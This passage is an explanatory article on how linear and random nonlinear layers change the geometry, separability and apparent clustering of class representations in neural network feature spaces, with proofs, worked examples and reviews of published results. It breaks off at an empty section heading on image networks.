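# How linear transformations change class clusters in neural network feature spaces

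## What a linear map can and cannot do to a cluster

For each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers called the input's activation vector at that layer. The layer's feature space is the space containing these vectors. A layer that computes 768 numbers has a 768-dimensional feature space, and each input is one point in it. Inputs that share a label or a concept often land near one another. For example, the activation vectors of all photographs of dogs form a class cluster, and their average is the class mean.

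Researchers use the shape of these clusters to infer how a network represents concepts. If one class forms two clumps, they may infer that the network distinguishes two sub-concepts, and if two class means are at right angles, that it represents two concepts as unrelated. These inferences depend on distances and angles. Multiplying every vector by one fixed matrix, called a linear map (or an affine map if a constant vector is then added), can change both greatly without losing any information. It is therefore hard to tell which findings are properties of the network and which depend on the choice of coordinates.

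### Where linear maps occur

A standard layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector b, and then applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate. This function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The multiplication and addition together form an affine map.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain further linear steps. A transformer keeps a running vector for each word or word fragment, and each layer adds its output to that vector. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) singles out two places where fixed matrices act on this vector. Attention, which carries information from one position in the text to another, passes everything it carries through the same pair of matrices. The final readout then uses a matrix to convert the last vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary.

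The analyst then adds linear steps that the network never performed. Saurez and colleagues subtract the average of all class vectors before comparing classes, to remove what the classes have in common (such as "being a country"). In *EMOTION2SKILL*, Lin, Geng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 short stories for each of 27 emotions, averaged the activation vectors for each emotion and subtracted the overall average. They then projected out the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most. Each of these steps is reasonable but changes the angles between the emotions.

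### Three facts and their proofs

Two classes are linearly separable when a hyperplane, a flat boundary, divides them. This means there is a vector w and a number c such that w·x + c is positive for every x in one class and negative for every x in the other. If two classes are separable after a linear map A, then some w and c give w·(Ax) + c the right sign for every point x. But w·(Ax) = (Aᵀw)·x, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A, so the vector Aᵀw with the same c separates the original classes. A linear map therefore cannot make inseparable classes linearly separable. The same is true if the map also adds a constant vector b, because w·b is a constant that can be included in c.

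The same identity applies to classes that overlap. Any flat boundary drawn after the map either divides the points exactly as some flat boundary would have before it or puts them all on one side, so the map cannot raise the best accuracy a linear classifier can reach. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, using a nonlinear readout in place of the usual matrix. The readout reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the same activation vectors, reached about 20%. The activations contained the answer, but applying a matrix to them before the probe would not have made it any more accessible to a linear classifier.

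If A is invertible, meaning that it never sends two different vectors to the same place, the converse holds too, and separable classes stay separable. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* for maps into a space of equal or higher dimension. The key step is that Aᵀ then reaches every vector, so any separating w can be written as Aᵀv, and v separates the classes after the map. They also checked the result on a vision transformer, a network for images, trained to recognise 200 classes. They carried boundaries from one side of the network's own weight matrices to the other and compared where each image fell relative to each boundary. Of 7.2 billion comparisons, 84 differed, about as many as one would expect from rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

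The theorem concerns the best boundary that exists, which a training procedure may not find. Wei and colleagues got different estimates when they searched for the boundary separately before and after applying the same matrix, and they kept the better one. If a probe's accuracy rises after an invertible rescaling, the rescaling has made the optimisation easier but has not made the classes more separable.

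So the nonlinear steps must do the separating. Keup and Helias (2022), in *Origami in N dimensions*, compare the nonlinearity to a hammer and the affine map to the positioning of the metal on the anvil. Suppose one class occupies the interval from −1 to 1 and another surrounds it, with values below −2 or above 2. No single threshold separates them. The linear map x → (x, −x) places the line diagonally in a plane, where the two coordinates always sum to zero, and a linear boundary still cannot separate the classes. ReLU then folds the line at the origin, so the sum of the coordinates becomes the absolute value of x, and a threshold of 1.5 on that sum separates the classes. The linear map is still needed, because ReLU applied directly to x would send every negative value to zero, where points from both classes would overlap.

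Second, an invertible linear map preserves the number of peaks in a cluster. Let p be the probability density of the activation vectors and let A be a square invertible matrix. A small box of volume v around a point x becomes a slanted box of volume |det A|·v around Ax, and it holds the same share of the points. The density at Ax is therefore p(x)/|det A|. Since the divisor is the same everywhere and the map sends neighbourhoods of x to neighbourhoods of Ax, x is a local peak exactly when Ax is one. This argument does not hold for nonlinear maps, which stretch some regions more than others, or for linear maps that are not invertible.

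The third fact is about those last maps, which have a null space, a set of directions that they send to zero. Because A is linear, it sends the mean of a class to the mean of the mapped points. Two class means μ₁ and μ₂ therefore coincide after the map exactly when A(μ₁ − μ₂) = 0, that is, when their difference lies in the null space. Perfect linear separation is then impossible, because a boundary with one class entirely on its positive side and the other entirely on its negative side would put the shared mean on both sides. Any matrix that reduces the number of dimensions has a null space. For example, a matrix that maps 1,536 dimensions to 384 sends at least 1,152 independent directions to zero.

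### Splitting and merging in the plane

A concept's activation vectors might form two equal subgroups in a plane, centred at (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). Each subgroup is Gaussian, with standard deviation 2 in x and 0.1 in y, so the two look like long, thin streaks, one just above the other.

When set to find two clusters, k-means, a common clustering algorithm, searches for the division that minimises the average squared distance between the points and the centre of their own cluster. Before any division that average is 4.26, of which x contributes 4. Dividing the data into left and right halves reduces it to about 1.71, while separating the two streaks reduces it only to 4.01. K-means therefore cuts across both streaks, and neither of its clusters corresponds to a streak.

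Multiplying every vector by the diagonal matrix diag(0.1, 4) shrinks x tenfold and stretches y fourfold. The subgroups now have centres at y = ±2 and standard deviations of 0.2 in x and 0.4 in y. The left–right cut lowers the average squared distance to the cluster centre only from 4.20 to 4.17, while separating the subgroups lowers it to 0.20, so k-means finds them immediately. The data now look like two clusters instead of one, although the density had two peaks, ten standard deviations apart in y, both before and after the map. Applying the inverse map, diag(10, 0.25), would make the two clusters look like one again.

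A linear map can also change the number of density peaks an analyst counts, at least if the analyst estimates the density by replacing each point with a round blur of fixed size. With a blur of standard deviation 0.5, the original streaks merge into one peak, but after the map the same blur gives two.

This is a general weakness of methods that group points by distance. *An Affine-Invariant Bayesian Cluster Process* (2016) lists k-means, hierarchical clustering and spectral clustering among those that can fail after a change of coordinates, because a point's nearest neighbours may then belong to another cluster. In *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering*, Brubaker and Vempala (2008) discuss earlier algorithms for sorting points drawn from several Gaussians. They claim that for every mixture such an algorithm can sort, some linear map that is not very extreme makes it fail. Their standard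 hard case is a pair of "parallel pancakes", two flat clusters lying face to face. The two streaks are a two-dimensional example.

Merging classes is easier. If two classes have means at (0, 1) and (0, −1), the map diag(1, 0), which keeps x and deletes y, sends both means to the origin. The classes become indistinguishable if they had the same distribution in x. Otherwise they still differ. For example, if one class gathers near x = 0 and the other near x = ±3, a nonlinear rule could still tell them apart even though their means agree. Methods that erase a concept by projection rely on this kind of merger. The map diag(1, 0.01) is invertible, so it loses no information in principle, but it leaves the means only 0.02 apart, and any noise added afterwards may hide the difference.

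### How far angles can move

The angular spread of a class is the range of directions, seen from the origin, that its vectors cover. If a class covers directions up to 10° on either side of the x axis, stretching y by a factor of 5 increases the slope of its edge from tan 10° ≈ 0.176 to 0.882, which corresponds to about 41°. The total spread grows from 20° to about 83°. A class with the same initial spread around the y axis shrinks to about 2° on either side. The same matrix thus makes one class look diffuse and another look tight, though only the coordinates have changed.

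There is an exact limit to such effects. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which an invertible map stretches any vector (its condition number). If two vectors form an angle θ before the map and θ′ after it, then

tan(θ/2)/κ ≤ tan(θ′/2) ≤ κ·tan(θ/2).

Lin and Sinnamon (2012), in *The Generalized Wielandt Inequality in Inner Product Spaces*, prove this form of an older result that goes back to Wielandt, who treated lines at right angles, and to Bauer and Householder, who allowed any starting angle. The proof is short. In the plane that contains the two vectors u and v, there are two perpendicular directions that stay perpendicular under the map; call their stretch factors s and S, with s the smaller. Areas in this plane grow by sS, which gives

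|Au||Av| sin θ′ = sS |u||v| sin θ.

A second calculation gives

|Au||Av|(1 + cos θ′) ≥ s² |u||v|(1 + cos θ).

We divide the first line by the second and use tan(θ/2) = sin θ/(1 + cos θ) to get tan(θ′/2) ≤ (S/s)·tan(θ/2). Since S/s is at most κ, the upper bound follows. Replacing v with −v in the same argument gives the lower bound.

The stretched cone reaches the upper bound because its two edges start 20° apart and stretching multiplies tan 10° by exactly κ = 5. A map with κ = 5 can leave two perpendicular vectors anywhere from about 23° to 157° apart. A claim that two concepts are "orthogonal" in some feature space is therefore only as strong as the reasons for measuring angles in those coordinates.

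The bound does not apply when the origin moves. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are about 11° apart and have a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are 180° apart and have a cosine of −1. The distance between them is still 2. Any two different class means become opposites in this way when their common average is subtracted, whatever network they come from. The effect is weaker with more classes. If K centred vectors have equal length, their average pairwise cosine must be −1/(K − 1) because they sum to zero. For 27 emotions, that is about −0.04. These negative values are not evidence that the concepts are opposed, because the subtraction guarantees them.

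### Peaks that a projection creates

An invertible map cannot add a peak to a cluster, but a projection can. Spread points evenly around a circle of radius 1. They form a single connected cluster, a ring, with no gap anywhere. Project them onto the x axis. A point at angle φ lands at x = cos φ, and a short arc of length dφ covers a stretch of the axis of length |sin φ| dφ. Two arcs, an upper and a lower one, land on each x, and each carries a share dφ/2π of the points. The density on the axis is therefore

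2 · (1/2π) / |sin φ| = 1/(π√(1 − x²)).

The projected density is lowest in the middle and rises without limit towards both ends. About 29% of the points land beyond ±0.9, against 6% between −0.1 and 0.1, although the two regions have the same total length. A histogram would show two well-defined groups, and anyone who saw only the histogram might well conclude that the concept has two variants, when it varies smoothly around a loop. If the points filled the disc evenly, the projected density would instead have a single peak in the middle.

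A Gaussian cluster cannot produce this effect, because every linear image of a Gaussian distribution is Gaussian and so has one peak (or has collapsed to a point). But a finite sample from a Gaussian can look non-Gaussian in some projections. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) reviews what is known about searching for "interesting" projections of points drawn from a pure Gaussian. If the points vastly outnumber the dimensions, every projection looks Gaussian. Otherwise, some projections look distinctly non-Gaussian, though there is a limit to how much they can differ from a Gaussian. With thousands of dimensions and a few thousand examples, a thorough enough search can therefore find structure that the underlying distribution does not have.

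A projection can just as easily hide clusters that exist. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) proves that when a large number of high-dimensional vectors have nearly equal lengths and nearly right angles between them, most one-dimensional projections look close to Gaussian, whatever structure the data have. A random direction therefore tends to hide clusters, but if a direction is chosen because its projection looks clustered, those clusters may not exist in the original data.

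### Whitening, Mahalanobis distance and scatter

One response is to whiten the data, which puts them into standard coordinates, before measuring anything. Let μ be the mean of the data and Σ their covariance matrix, which records the variance along each axis and how the axes vary together. Whitening replaces each x by W(x − μ), where the matrix W satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The whitened data have variance one in every direction, and no two coordinates are correlated. This condition is called isotropy.

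Many matrices can whiten the same data. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) compares several, including ZCA whitening, which uses Σ^(−1/2), and PCA whitening, which first rotates the data so that their main axes of variation become the coordinate axes. Any two whitening matrices for the same data differ only by a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Distances and angles between whitened points are therefore the same under all of them, but individual coordinates can differ, so a claim about what a particular coordinate encodes after whitening depends on which matrix was used.

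The ordinary distance between two whitened points has a name of its own. It is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)),

which measures a difference in units of the data's own spread in that direction. An invertible map A leaves it alone, provided that one recomputes the covariance. The difference x − y becomes A(x − y), Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and in the formula every A cancels against an inverse.

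The distance does depend on which points are used to compute the covariance Σ. For the two streaks, the covariance within each subgroup gives a distance of 1/0.1 = 10 between the centres. The covariance of all points together gives 1.96, because it includes the gap between the streaks in the spread. For two equal groups, the distance computed with the overall covariance can never exceed 2, so whitening with it leaves clearly distinct pairs of groups and extremely distinct ones at almost the same distance.

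In the example, whitening makes k-means choose the correct cut. The average squared distance in whitened coordinates is 2, and the left–right cut reduces it to 1.36, while the correct cut reduces it to 1.04. Applying an invertible linear map before whitening doesn't change the result, because it changes the whitened data only by a rotation, which doesn't affect k-means. But principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, can't single out a direction after whitening because the variance is equal in all of them. Brubaker and Vempala solve this by giving points far from the origin less weight after whitening. Either the mean then shifts or one direction stands out in variance. They project the data onto the direction of the shift, or onto the one that stands out, and cut at the widest gap. For two Gaussians, the method works whenever the gap between the means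 in some direction is large enough relative to the spread in that direction, however wide the clusters are in others.

When class labels are available, two matrices summarise the geometry. The within-class scatter matrix S_W adds up, over all points, the products (x − x̄ᵢ)(x − x̄ᵢ)ᵀ, where x̄ᵢ is the mean of the class to which x belongs. The between-class scatter matrix S_B does the same for the class means around the overall mean x̄, with each class weighted by its number of points nᵢ:

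S_B = Σᵢ nᵢ (x̄ᵢ − x̄)(x̄ᵢ − x̄)ᵀ.

Two popular measures reduce the scatter matrices S_B and S_W to a single number. The ratio tr(S_B)/tr(S_W), where tr (the trace) is the sum of the diagonal entries, compares total squared distances. The quantity tr(S_W⁻¹S_B) compares the two matrices direction by direction. *Parallel feature selection based on the trace ratio criterion* (2022) interprets it as a sum of squared Mahalanobis distances from the class means to the overall mean. An invertible A changes each scatter matrix from S to ASAᵀ, which leaves tr(S_W⁻¹S_B) unchanged but can change tr(S_B)/tr(S_W).

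### Which measures survive an invertible map

The two streaks, with the subgroups now treated as two classes, show how large the difference can be.

| Measure | Original coordinates | After diag(0.1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of points on the wrong side of the best line | about 3 in 10 million | about 3 in 10 million |
| Mahalanobis distance between class means (within-class covariance) | 10 | 10 |
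| tr(S_W⁻¹S_B) | 25 | 25 |
| Euclidean distance between class means | 1 | 4 |
| Cosine between the points that start at (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) | 0.88 | −0.98 |
| Average silhouette score | below 0.2 | above 0.8 |
| tr(S_B)/tr(S_W) | 0.06 | 20 |

The silhouette score compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Values near 1 indicate tight, distant clusters, and values near 0 indicate overlap. A researcher using either this score or the plain trace ratio would conclude that the classes are heavily mixed on the left and very well separated on the right. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) found that random matrices can also raise or lower a distance-based score.

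Cosine similarity is the most disputed of the measures that change. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) examines models that learn one vector for each user and one for each item, as in a film recommender, and predict a rating from the product of the two. Multiplying all user vectors by an invertible diagonal matrix D and all item vectors by D⁻¹ leaves every prediction the same but changes the cosines between items, so training may produce almost any value for them. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem is training objectives that leave the angles undetermined, and that requiring the model to keep all its vectors at length one removes this freedom. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) agrees with the first paper, extends its argument to invertible maps of neural representations in general,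 and recommends that analysts prefer quantities that such maps leave unchanged.

The reply is correct when its condition holds, but few hidden layers meet that condition. In a transformer without normalisation steps, you could multiply everything that writes to the running vector by an invertible matrix M and everything that reads from it by M⁻¹. The network would produce the same outputs, but the angles between its internal vectors could be quite different. Real transformers have normalisation steps, which divide each vector by something close to its length, and an arbitrary M would change their results. It would also change the results of ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately. So the coordinates of a trained network are not wholly arbitrary, and a cosine may well be meaningful where the network depends on lengths or angles, though this has to be shown case by case.

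The invariant measures also have problems when there are too few examples for the number of dimensions. *Simultaneous model-based clustering and visualization in the Fisher discriminative subspace* (2011) points out that S_W often has no inverse when the space has very many dimensions or the sample is small. With a thousand examples in a 4,096-dimensional layer, it never has one. The usual fix is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to S_W before inverting it, but this destroys the invariance because applying A changes S_W and not the identity matrix. Another fix is to work only within the subspace that the data span. If there are no more examples than dimensions, this is generally worse, because whitening places every pair of points at the same distance and a hyperplane can separate any labelling of them, even a random one. Mahalanobis distance and linear separability then give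 the same result for every network and every concept, and they can distinguish between them only when the examples comfortably outnumber the dimensions.

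## Random weight matrices: what an untrained layer does to classes

The matrix diag(0.1, 4) pulls the two streaks apart because it is tailored to them. A network's initial weight matrices have random entries, so they don't depend on the classes. Their effect on class clusters is therefore a baseline for judging a trained layer. If a random layer produces the same clusters as a trained one, those clusters cannot be attributed to training.

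### An experiment with 10,000 artificial data sets

In *How deep is deep enough?*, Schilling, Metzner and colleagues introduce a score for class separation, the Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV). They first standardise each coordinate, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and halve the result. Then they compute the average distance between two points of the same class, averaged over the classes, and the average distance between points of two different classes, averaged over all pairs of classes. With D for the number of dimensions,

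GDV = (mean within-class distance − mean between-class distance)/√D.

A lower GDV means better separation. Randomly shuffled labels give a GDV of about 0. Two classes of equal size that have each collapsed to a single point give −1, because after standardising and halving they differ by 1 in every coordinate and so lie √D apart. Two round Gaussian clusters centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1) give −0.72 if their standard deviation is 0.2 and −0.14 if it is 1.

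The GDV standardises each coordinate separately, so stretching the axes does not change it. The two streaks would have the same GDV before and after diag(0.1, 4), although their silhouette score changes greatly. A matrix that mixes coordinates can still change the GDV.

Schilling and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial data sets, each with 2 to 10 dimensions, 2 to 10 classes and 1 to 100 points per class. They placed the class centres at random in a cube of side 1 and scattered the points around them with standard deviations between 0 and 1, so most classes overlapped heavily. The GDV ranged from about −0.4 to 0, with a mean of −0.115. They then multiplied each data set by its own random square matrix, with entries drawn uniformly from −10 to 10.

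The change in GDV ranged from about −0.1 to +0.1 and averaged +0.008, a slight worsening. This is probably partly because some of the original axes carry little noise. Standardising gives these axes as much weight as the noisy ones, whereas a random matrix mixes noise into every coordinate.

The average is small despite large individual changes; a shift of 0.1 is nearly as large as the mean score. These shifts don't reflect any change in linear separability, because a random square matrix of this kind is invertible with probability one. The best linear classifier therefore does exactly as well after the transformation as before.

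In one variant of the experiment, the matrices doubled the number of dimensions, and the distribution of GDV changes stayed the same. Adding a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, spread the changes slightly more widely and raised their average to +0.011. Multiplying every coordinate by 10 and then applying the logistic function, with no random matrix, gave the only clear improvement. It changed the GDV by −0.031 on average, which is 27% of the original mean. The paper's text gives "more than 35 percent", which does not match its own numbers.

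Multiplying by 10 cannot change the GDV, so the improvement must come from the logistic function. After the scaling, the function works almost like a step at zero, turning an original value of 0.3 into 0.95 and −0.3 into 0.05. The random matrices also produced large numbers that pushed the logistic function towards its flat ends, but without a similar improvement. The effect probably depends on how these particular data lie relative to their axes.

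### Why large random matrices preserve clusters

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a random matrix changes much less there. If G is a matrix with k rows whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/k, and u is a vector of length 1, then each coordinate of Gu is Gaussian with variance 1/k. The squared length of Gu is the sum of the squares of these k coordinates, which is the same as the average of k squared standard Gaussians. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is √(2/k).

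In the artificial data sets, where k is between 2 and 10, that standard deviation ranges from 100% of the squared length at k = 2 to 45% at k = 10. At k = 768 it is 5%. The same figures apply to squared distances, because the difference between two activation vectors is also a vector.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this from one distance to all distances in a data set. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) explains that the probability that a given squared length changes by more than a fraction ε is at most 2·exp(−ckε²), where c is a constant. There are n(n − 1)/2 distances among n points, and the probability that at least one changes too much is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. Because each probability falls exponentially with k, a k proportional to (log n)/ε² is enough to keep this sum small, regardless of the number of dimensions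 before the map.

Rojo and Nguyen (2010), in *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, quote an explicit version of the condition,

k ≥ 24 ln n/(3ε² − 2ε³),

and show how to lower it by 13% to 30%. For 10,000 points and ε = 0.2 it gives 2,126 dimensions. A random matrix with that many rows can keep all 50 million squared distances within 20% of their original values, and so the distances themselves within about 10%. Nobody has to look at the data when choosing the matrix. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a slightly larger k makes the first random draw succeed with high probability.

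The map also nearly preserves angles if the origin is one of the points, because it nearly preserves the three sides of the triangle formed by the origin and any two vectors, and these sides determine the angle between the vectors. A wide random matrix therefore keeps tight classes tight and distant classes far apart. Jain proves that a linear map fitted to the data can use somewhat fewer dimensions, with log(2 + ε²n) replacing log n in the required dimension. For 10,000 points and ε = 0.2, this lowers the logarithm only from 9.2 to 6.0. Earlier work by Larsen and Nelson and by Alon and Klartag showed that for the hardest data sets, even nonlinear maps cannot improve on Jain's bound by more than a constant factor.

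*Dimensionality reduction for homological stability and global structure preservation* (2025) points out that the lemma's guarantee does not extend to projections into one, two or three dimensions, which are the ones used for plots. For k = 2, the projection multiplies the squared distance between two points by a random factor with mean 1. This factor falls below 0.1 with probability 1 − e^(−0.1), or nearly 10%, so about one in ten pairs of class means will appear less than a third as far apart as they should.

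### Adding ReLU pulls directions together

An untrained layer usually applies ReLU after its random matrix, and ReLU changes angles systematically. Let x and y be unit vectors separated by an angle θ, and let w be one row of the matrix, with independent Gaussian entries. After ReLU, this row contributes to the inner product of the two outputs only if w·x and w·y are both positive.

Only the part of w that lies in the plane of x and y matters, and its direction is equally likely to be any direction in that plane. The directions that give two positive products cover an angle of π − θ (in radians). Averaging the product of the two outputs over this range gives (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/2π. The average squared output for one vector is 1/2, because ReLU removes half of a symmetric distribution. If the layer is wide enough for averages to be reliable, the new angle θ′ therefore satisfies

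cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

*A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs* (Nachum, Hazła and colleagues, 2021) traces this formula to Cho and Saul (2009). The formula maps an angle of 90° to about 71° and an angle of 30° to about 28°. Vectors that point in opposite directions end up at 90°, the largest angle possible between vectors without negative entries.

The effect compounds with each layer. After ten layers, an initial angle of 90° shrinks to about 29° and one of 30° to about 19°. With enough layers, all inputs of equal length end up at nearly the same point. Nachum and colleagues explain that this makes a deep network hard to train because the update to a neuron's weights is proportional to the vector it receives. If every input produces nearly the same vector, the weights can move only along one line.

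The formula applies to fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives the whole input. A convolutional layer instead applies the same small filters to each patch of an image. Nachum and colleagues found that one random convolutional layer with 100 filters and ReLU left the angles between natural images almost unchanged. They explain this using black-and-white images with large uniform areas. When two such images are compared, most pairs of corresponding patches either are identical, so the angle between them is already zero, or include a black patch, which adds nothing to the inner product before or after the layer.

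### The dispute over random Gaussian networks

*Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein, 2015) argued that this shrinking of angles could help classification. The paper assumed, as many researchers do, that inputs of the same class tend to form small angles and inputs of different classes large ones. It then presented a theorem that a random ReLU layer shrinks the distance between two inputs more when the angle between them is small. Such a layer would pull each class together while keeping different classes relatively far apart, before any training.

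For a wide layer, their theorem puts the squared distance between two outputs close to

½‖x − y‖² + ‖x‖‖y‖ψ, where ψ = (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π.

The plus sign should be a minus sign. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their inner product. After the layer, the squared lengths are ½‖x‖² and ½‖y‖², and twice the inner product is ‖x‖‖y‖(cos θ + ψ), by the calculation that gave the angle formula. The squared distance is therefore ½‖x − y‖² − ‖x‖‖y‖ψ.

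Opposite unit vectors provide a quick check. Their outputs each have squared length ½ and no negative entries, so the squared distance between them is at most 1. The published formula gives 3, and the corrected one gives 1.

*Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) identified the error and concluded the opposite, that distances shrink more when the angle is large. The two formulas compare as follows for vectors of length 1.

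| Angle before the layer | Angle after | Squared distance kept, published formula | Squared distance kept, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 28° | 56% | 44% |
| 60° | 52° | 61% | 39% |
| 90° | 71° | 66% | 34% |
| 120° | 84° | 70% | 30% |
| 180° | 90° | 75% | 25% |

Suppose two inputs of one class are 30° apart and two inputs of different classes are 90° apart. The squared distance between the classes is then 7.5 times the squared distance within the class. A random layer lowers this ratio to 5.7, whereas the published formula gives an increase to 8.9. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2020) acknowledged in *Erratum* that the formula was wrong and said that the error affected only one claim of the original paper, but that claim was the one that would have made random layers useful for telling classes apart.

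Much of the original paper still holds. Its theorem about angles is correct and agrees with the formula above. Since θ′ always increases with θ, a random layer preserves the order of the angles, so the pair that was closest in direction before the layer is still closest after it. Each squared distance shrinks to between a quarter and a half of its original size, so a single layer does not collapse distances. Giryes and colleagues noted that a random layer does not use labels. If a point forms the same angle with a member of its own class and with a member of another class, the layer changes both angles by the same amount.

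Their measurements on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, fit this more modest account. They compared a network with random weights to networks of the same design at three stages of training. For pairs of images, they divided the distance at the last convolutional layer by the distance between the original images. In the random network, these ratios centred on 1 for both same-class and different-class pairs, so the network tended to preserve distances regardless of class.

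Training changed the ratios for randomly chosen pairs only slightly. The difference was clearer in the distances from each image to the farthest member of its own class and to the nearest member of another class. The trained networks shrank the first distance more than the random network did and enlarged the second, and the effect grew as training continued. This result does not depend on the faulty formula. It suggests that training works mainly on the images near the boundaries between classes, which have little effect on an average over all pairs.

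### Random layers can still make classes separable

A random ReLU layer can make classes linearly separable even if it shrinks the distances between them. The folding example in the previous section used one hand-picked map, but in a layer with many random neurons, some will fold the space in places that help separate the classes.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, give conditions under which two random layers make two classes linearly separable with high probability. Each class must consist of finitely many convex pieces, with a gap between any two pieces from different classes. The weights are Gaussian, and the biases are drawn uniformly from a range around zero, which must be wide enough in the first layer.

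In the proof, after the first layer, a hyperplane can separate each piece of the negative class from the whole positive class, though different pieces may need different hyperplanes. The second layer provides enough nonlinear features to combine these hyperplanes into one boundary, and only that final boundary has to be fitted to the data.

If m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of neurons in the two layers, sufficient widths are

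m₁ ≥ Cθ₁(1 + ω² + log(48N₊N₋/η)) and m₂ ≥ Cθ₂(1 + ω²).

Here N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of pieces in the two classes, η is the permitted probability of failure, and C is a constant. The quantity ω, called a Gaussian width, measures how many different directions lead from one class to the other. For each pair of pieces, one takes all unit vectors pointing from points of one piece to points of the other, finds their largest inner product with a random Gaussian vector, and averages this maximum over random Gaussian vectors. The largest average for any pair is ω. Its square is at most the number of dimensions that these directions span, and it can be far smaller.

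Earlier guarantees could require wider networks. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) also used two layers, but the width of the second could grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (2022) used only one layer, but its width could also grow exponentially. Both results covered only classes of bounded size.

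The new bounds still do not give a practical way to choose a width. The proof does not give C a value, and the factors θ₁ and θ₂ grow exponentially as the gap between the classes shrinks relative to their distance from the origin. θ₂ also grows exponentially with the number of negative pieces. Finely interwoven classes, as photographs of cats and dogs may be in pixel space, could need a very large network.

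In simple cases, though, small layers are enough. Liu and Yang placed four flat ellipsoids in 1,024 dimensions, with each class at two opposite corners of a rectangle, so that no hyperplane could separate the classes. With ω² = 0.5, layers of 16 and 24 neurons separated them in at least 190 of 200 random trials, whether the relevant directions spanned 32 or 512 dimensions. With ω² = 3, the layers needed 56 and 256 neurons.

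For classes that extend to infinity, a gap between them does not guarantee that a random network will make them linearly separable. Suppose the positive class consists of two endless strips, with y between 1 and 2 and between −2 and −1, and the negative class is the strip with y between −½ and ½, all for x ≥ 0. Where x is large enough, it alone determines which neurons are active, so the network acts as an affine map. It therefore sends the negative point (x, 0) halfway between the images of the positive points (x, 1) and (x, −1), and no hyperplane can separate a midpoint from its two ends. Random networks of any fixed depth and width fail on this example with probability one, although two hand-picked neurons, ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), make the classes separable. Liu and Yang exclude such cases by requiring that the directions from one piece to another, together with all their positive multiples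 and limits, contain no complete line. Bounded pieces with a gap between them always meet this requirement.

The null space of the first weight matrix W also limits separation. If two points x and y differ only by a vector in this null space, then Wx = Wy, and no later layer can separate them. Liu and Yang use this to prove that narrow layers must sometimes fail. In their example, each class contains an r-dimensional cone with half-angle α that opens away from the other class. If the null space of W passes through the inside of the cone, it contains a point x of one class and the point −x of the other, and W sends both to zero. A similar collision can happen in the second layer. The probability of separating the classes is therefore at most min(m₁, m₂)/(r sin² α), where m₁ and m₂ are the widths of the two layers. For r = 1,000 and α = 45°, if either layer has 100 neurons, this probability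 is at most 1/5, however wide the other layer is.

Such collisions require classes that extend widely in many directions. To make two particular classes coincide, you would have to choose the null space with those classes in mind, because the null space of a random matrix has zero probability of containing the difference between their means. By the calculation for Gu above, a suitably scaled random matrix that reduces 1,536 dimensions to 384 usually keeps the squared distance between the means within about 7% of its original value.

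### Untrained networks as controls

Clusters in a trained network's feature space may come from the input rather than from training. A wide random matrix preserves the clusters in its input, and random ReLU layers preserve the order of the angles between inputs while drawing all directions closer together. If photographs of beaches and forests form two groups in some layer, the reason may be that beaches are bright and forests dark, not that the network learned to separate them.

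The same caution applies to linear probes. A probe may fail on the input but succeed on an untrained layer because random weights and a nonlinearity have made the classes linearly separable. High accuracy therefore shows that a linear classifier can read the concept from that layer, but not that training made it readable.

Any claim about learning therefore needs an untrained network of the same architecture as a control. The analyst feeds it the same inputs, computes the same score or trains the same probe, and repeats this with several sets of random weights to see how much the result varies. Only the difference between the trained and untrained networks' results can count as an effect of training. For a language model's vocabulary, randomly drawn word vectors can serve as a similar control.

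In fully connected networks that Schilling and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the GDV improved from about −0.03 for the original images to about −0.1 after 15 layers. A single random matrix caused larger changes in some of their artificial data sets. The comparison is rough, because the trained layers had more than a hundred neurons each and random changes should be smaller there. Running the same images through untrained copies of the networks would show how much of the improvement came from training.

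## Single steps of a trained image network: linear, ReLU and pooling compared

A wide random layer largely preserves the clusters it receives, so a marked tightening of classes has to come from training. In a trained image network, linear steps (convolutions and fully connected layers), ReLU, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small patch of the image, might each produce it. In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) measured class geometry before and after each of these operations in AlexNet and VGG-16, two networks that sort photographs into ImageNet categories.

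### How many classes a layer can hold

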